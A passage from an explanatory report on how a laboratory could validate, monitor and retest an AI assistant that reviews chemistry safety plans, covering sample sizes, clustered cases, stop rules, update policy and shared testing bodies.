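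Even then, a bad version may get through. A version with a true rate of exactly 1% has a chance of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, of producing 299 clean cases. If all six versions were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)⁶ ≈ 26%.

To bring this below 5%, the department would need 475 clean cases per version, or 2,850 a year. Researchers are still developing formal tests for updates, and *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate meant to block false improvements. A simpler remedy is to accept fewer updates. With two a year, the department needs only 598 cases in total, and the chance of passing at least one such version falls to about 10%.

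### When 300 cases are worth 90

Test cases are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. A department short of plans might take 30 old ones and write ten variants of each, changing the quantities or abbreviating a reagent. If the assistant doesn't know that a reagent in one plan reacts with water, it may fail all ten variants of that plan. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale for counting such groups. A group counts as one case if its members always succeed or fail together, and each member counts in full if their results are unrelated.

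*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives an approximation for everything in between. The *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance, is 1 + ρ(*B* − 1). *B* is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, with 1 meaning identical. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

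Correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. With a ρ of 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. At the same ρ, 300 plans in groups of ten would be equivalent to about 90 independent plans. Finding no errors in them would limit the error rate to roughly 3.3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent plans would give.

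If a test finds no critical errors, the department can't estimate how strongly such errors cluster and would have to guess ρ. The cautious choice is to count each original plan once, so the 300 variants count as only 30 cases. Submitting one plan several times helps catch errors that appear only occasionally, but the department should still count it as one plan, and fail it if any run fails.

A test set may also have the wrong mix of plans. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests re-weighting results to match expected use. Suppose half of the test plans involve scale-up, but only 10% of the department's real plans do. If the assistant overlooks something in 12% of the scale-up plans and 4% of the others, the raw average is 8%, but the expected rate in ordinary work is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%. The 12% should stay in the record so that the safety officer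 can see which plans to read more carefully.

Difficult cases can save a lot of testing. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur considers a test that provokes an error from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One run without an error provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts do for distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A department might try a plan with the hydride abbreviated to "LAH", no mention of the extinguisher, and a claim that the group has done this for years. A few plans like this could quickly expose a weak assistant. They can't show how often a good one errs in ordinary work, so the department needs ordinary plans as well.

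### An evidence file for the plan-review assistant

The file below is an example built from the cases in the earlier sections, and its numbers are illustrative. No regulator or accreditation body has issued such a format for AI laboratory assistants. The outline is adapted from *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), published by OLAS, Luxembourg's accreditation body. OLAS expects one file containing the method, its critical points, its measured performance, the decision on whether it is fit for purpose, and the monitoring that follows.

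The first page states the *intended use and exclusions*, much like the statement of fitness under ISO/IEC 17025. It covers written plans in English, signed by two people, for up to 50 grams of a flammable or water-reactive solid. It excludes toxic gases, explosives, photographs of equipment and any control of equipment. The page also records the model version, the date of the instructions and the set of reference documents.

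The *severity-weighted scenarios* come next. Two experienced chemists agree on the hazards in about 300 old plans, each from different work, and decide in advance how serious it would be to miss each hazard. Suppose they give a minor error 1 point, a significant one 10 and a critical one 100. Version A makes 40 minor errors and 5 significant ones, for 90 points. Version B makes 20 minor errors, 4 significant ones and 1 critical one, for 160. A is the better assistant, even though it makes 45 errors and B makes 25.

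The weights are still a judgment, and a version could offset a critical error by making a hundred fewer minor ones. The file therefore needs a separate limit for critical errors, such as none in 299 plans. A small department that can find only 60 suitable plans should write "below 5%" in the file rather than claim a lower rate. It should also start with its most dangerous plans, because if the assistant makes a critical error early, such as recommending water for a hydride fire, nobody needs to grade the rest.

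For the *comparison with competent reviewers*, the department takes 120 plans, each with one known omission. One reviewer reads each plan without the assistant's list, and a different reviewer reads it with the list. The reviewers should have experience with these materials and their usual amount of time, because tired or untrained reviewers would be too easy to beat. If reviewers with the list catch 18 omissions that those without it miss, and miss 6 that those without it catch, the improvement is 12 plans out of 120, or 10 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 2 to 18 points, which would be good evidence that the assistant helps. With 30 plans and the same proportions, the interval would include zero.

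If reviewers catch 27 of 30 errors in the *trial with planted errors*, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper end of the 95% interval. If the assistant makes a critical error in at most 1% of plans, up to 0.26% of plans (1% × 26%) could contain an uncaught critical error, or about one every two years in a department with 200 plans a year.

This multiplication holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the assistant's own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites an older result about systems that fail only when every component fails. If the failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system. For instance, the assistant and the reviewers might both go wrong on the same unfamiliar reagent. In the worst case, the reviewers would catch none of the assistant's critical errors,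 and the limit would stay at 1%, or two plans a year. The planted errors should therefore be copies of mistakes the assistant has made, as far as possible.

Three months of *shadow deployment*, with someone outside the review checking the hidden lists for urgent warnings, would cover about 50 plans. A clean result would still allow a rate as high as 5.8%, so this stage adds little statistical evidence. Its purpose is to find problems that old plans don't show, such as a new form that the assistant can't read.

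For *monitoring*, the department runs its fixed check plans every morning, has an expert reread a random sample of plans that looked fine, and records the model version with every list. In 2024 Innolitics, a device consultancy, proposed a similar check to the FDA, asking whether a nightly performance test would be enough to detect a cloud provider changing a model without notice. A daily test can catch a sudden change in behavior that the check plans cover, but it can't catch every change.

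The *stop rule* says who switches the assistant off, and when. A reasonable version is that one confirmed critical error in real work pauses the assistant until someone has found the cause, and a second within a year withdraws it until a full revalidation. The department should expect pauses. Over 200 plans, an assistant with a critical error rate of 0.5% has a 63% chance of making at least one such error and a 26% chance of making two or more. At a rate of 3%, the chance of two or more is 98%. The second threshold is therefore much better at distinguishing an acceptable assistant from a bad one. (The rule can count only errors that somebody notices, which is why the rereading matters.)

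Pausing use of the assistant also carries a risk. Suppose 50 plans a year contain an omission, and reviewers miss 20% of these when working alone but 10% with the assistant. Without the assistant, five more plans a year would go ahead with an uncaught omission, so a six-week pause would add about 0.6 on average. Most of these omissions wouldn't be critical. The added risk seems acceptable for finding out why an assistant recommended water for a hydride fire, but it is a reason to investigate quickly.

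At ten minutes per list and half an hour per review, the first validation takes about 200 hours: 50 for the scenarios, 120 for the comparison and 30 for a trial with 60 plans. That excludes the time needed to agree on the hazards in each plan. Few departments would spend that much time on an assistant that saves a safety officer an hour a week.

### The file for lookup and for equipment

The same file can be much shorter for an assistant that looks up safety data, but it needs another kind of evidence for one that controls equipment.

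| | Safety-data lookup | Plan review | Equipment control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test cases | Every value the laboratory uses | About 300 different plans | Simulated runs, then supervised runs with harmless liquids |
| Comparator | The supplier's safety data sheet | Reviewers without the assistant | The existing controller or operator |
| Trial with people | Whether workers open the cited sheet | Planted errors | Whether operators stop a bad run in time |
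| Shadow deployment | A few weeks | Three months | The assistant proposes commands but can't send them |
| Stop rule | An answer that contradicts the sheet | One confirmed critical error | Any command that reaches a safety limit |

A laboratory with 400 chemicals might need six properties of each, such as the flash point and suitable gloves. A computer can compare nearly all of these 2,400 answers with the safety data sheets overnight. Because the test covers every value, the laboratory doesn't need a confidence limit for a sample, but it still has to vary the wording of the questions. Checking whether workers open the sheets is also worthwhile, because the light testing is justified only if they do.

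For equipment, testing alone quickly becomes impractical. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 commands a day to a heater, and the laboratory will accept no more than one dangerous command in ten years, or one in 3.65 million. Showing that the assistant meets this limit would take about 11 million test commands without a dangerous one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

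The paper's alternative is to prove most of the behavior safe by reasoning and to test only the rest. In the laboratory, a separate thermostat could cut the power above 60 °C, whatever the assistant does. If that makes 99% of commands harmless, the laboratory has to test only the remaining 1%, and about 110,000 clean test commands from that 1% would be enough. *R-BED* likewise calls for enforcing limits on a system's authority outside the model. The thermostat also needs testing, but that is a familiar job for a technician.

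Error rates also add up across the steps of a procedure. If each of 20 steps has an error rate of up to 1%, as many as 20% of runs could contain an error. Testing complete runs usually takes less work, since 299 runs without an error limit the rate per run to 1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* studies tests that start an AI agent at prepared points partway through a task. The results may not carry over if these starting points differ from the ones the agent reaches in use. For example, a flask that a colleague has placed neatly on the heater is easier to work with than one the robot put there itself. The results also may not carry over if one hidden cause affects every attempt.

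### Which changes need new evidence

Gathering all the evidence again after every change would waste effort. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update requires reviewing only the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions it affects. The list of hazards in each old plan and the scoring rules usually remain valid for a new model version. Evidence about the old model's answers can't be assumed to apply to the new model, even if the department has no time to test it. Models may sometimes change too quickly for the proposed use to be practical, according to the paper.

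The FDA's device rules also have three levels. A manufacturer records minor changes, makes planned ones under an authorized change plan, and submits the others for review. Those levels determine what permission a change needs, but a department has to decide how much to retest, and it could sort changes as follows.

| Level | Examples | What the department does |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | New page colors; a corrected spelling in the help text | Notes the reason and runs the daily check |
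| Partial retest | A corrected safety data sheet | Reruns the plans that involve the chemical, plus a random sample |
| Partial retest | A reworded instruction | Reruns all 299 plans, but not the trials with people unless the lists look different |
| Partial retest | A new safety officer | Repeats the trial with planted errors |
| Full revalidation | A new model version, a new class of material, larger quantities, control of equipment, or an unexplained failure in the daily check | Repeats the tests, the trial with planted errors and shadow deployment |

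*R-BED* counts every repair made by rewording the assistant's instructions as a new claim that needs its own evidence, and it treats adding a human reviewer the same way. If a safety officer finds that the assistant forgot an extinguisher and adds "always name the extinguisher," that change needs evidence before the matter is closed.

Small changes can also add up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this problem for AI systems that companies use internally. If each change looks immaterial by itself, none triggers a reassessment, however far the system has moved from the assessed version. A department could set a limit of ten small changes or six months, whichever comes first, and then run all 299 plans even if no single change called for it. Six months matches CLIA's interval for calibration checks.

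Of the rows in the table, the new model version takes the most time. The department wouldn't need to repeat the comparison with unaided reviewers, since their performance hasn't changed. Each update would still take about 50 hours for the plans and 30 for the planted errors, or 480 hours a year for six updates. Experts can save some time by first reading only the lists on which the old and new versions disagree about a hazard. They should also read a sample of the lists on which the versions agree, because both may have missed the same hazard.

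### Freezing a version or updating it

If a department keeps one passing version of its assistant for as long as possible, the evidence stays valid and the reviewers get to know that version's weaknesses. But models are improving quickly, so the older version may miss hazards that a newer one would catch.

ISO/IEC 17025 has a rule for a similar choice. Clause 7.2.1.3, as *Selection and Verification of Methods* reproduces it, requires a laboratory to use the "latest valid version" of a method unless that is inappropriate or impossible. The rule concerns methods that somebody maintains and revises, but the word "valid" is useful for AI models too, because a new model version isn't valid for the department's use until the department has evidence that it is.

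Suppose the frozen version makes a critical error in 1% of plans, and reviewers miss 10% of these errors. With 200 plans a year, an average of 0.2 plans a year would go ahead with an uncaught critical error. A new version with an error rate of 0.5% would halve this to 0.1. If validating the new version takes three months, the delay would lead to 0.025 more plans with uncaught errors on average, or one for every forty such delays.

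If the new version is worse, with an error rate of 3%, the figure rises to 0.6 a year. Adopting new versions without testing would then avoid 0.1 such plans a year when the version is better and add 0.4 when it is worse. On average, this would help only if fewer than one in five new versions were worse. Nobody knows the proportion for hazard advice, and a single department can avoid the risk by waiting three months, so it has a strong case for testing first.

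For a maker with 500 customers, the same three-month delay would mean about 12 plans with an uncaught critical error across all its customers. Makers therefore have less excuse than their customers for not testing at all, and good reason to test faster than customers can and to start before the release if the provider gives them early access.

A laboratory can't freeze a hosted model forever, because the provider will eventually retire it. A frozen assistant can also become dangerous when the laboratory starts using new materials or a supplier corrects a safety data sheet. The laboratory should therefore keep updating the reference documents, subject to the partial retest, even while the model stays the same.

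*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a middle course for systems that keep changing. It combines a comparison of each new version with the previous one, alert thresholds, and the ability to roll back. A department could accept one or two tested updates a year and keep the old version ready for as long as the provider offers it. If the version in use has a critical fault and the next one isn't ready, the department should go back to human review for the affected plans.

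### Who could pay

The laboratory is the obvious first choice to do the testing, because it knows its own work and would suffer any accident. But the testing would take 480 hours a year, about a quarter of a safety officer's time, and no ordinary department writes enough plans to test six versions properly. A university could divide the testing among several departments, but they would all have to use the same assistant with the same instructions.

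The assistant's maker can run thousands of cases and divide the cost among its customers, but it also wants a good result. Suppose it tries ten versions, each with a critical error rate of exactly 1%, on 299 cases each. There is a 40% chance that at least one will pass, and the maker could advertise that one. Customers would need to see all ten results to interpret that pass.

A shared testing body would have the strongest economic case. If 100 departments use the same assistant, each could spend 299 hours a year grading six versions at the 1% level. A shared body could instead test each version on 2,995 plans, which would lower the limit to 0.1% and take about 3,000 hours a year, or 30 hours per department.

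Laboratory accreditation already has a precedent for shared validation. In Luxembourg, OLAS lets a laboratory treat a method as standard if an independent body has validated it under ISO 16140-2 or an equivalent protocol. The laboratory then only has to confirm that it can apply the method correctly. Medical-device regulation may move the same way. Innolitics reads the FDA's discussion paper as open to shared benchmarks, a "common exam" that would replace separate test sets for each manufacturer.

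A shared body would have weaknesses of its own. Makers would learn to do well on its test unless the body kept the plans secret and replaced them regularly. A mistake in its answers would mislead every department. It could test only the assistant as sold, so a department that added its own instructions would lose part of the benefit.

The most workable division is probably for makers to pay a fixed fee per version, and for the body to choose the plans and publish every result, including the failures. Each department would then check the assistant on a few dozen of its own plans and run the trial with planted errors. Only the department can run that trial, because it tests the department's own reviewers. Makers may not agree to publication voluntarily, but universities that buy together could make it a condition of purchase.
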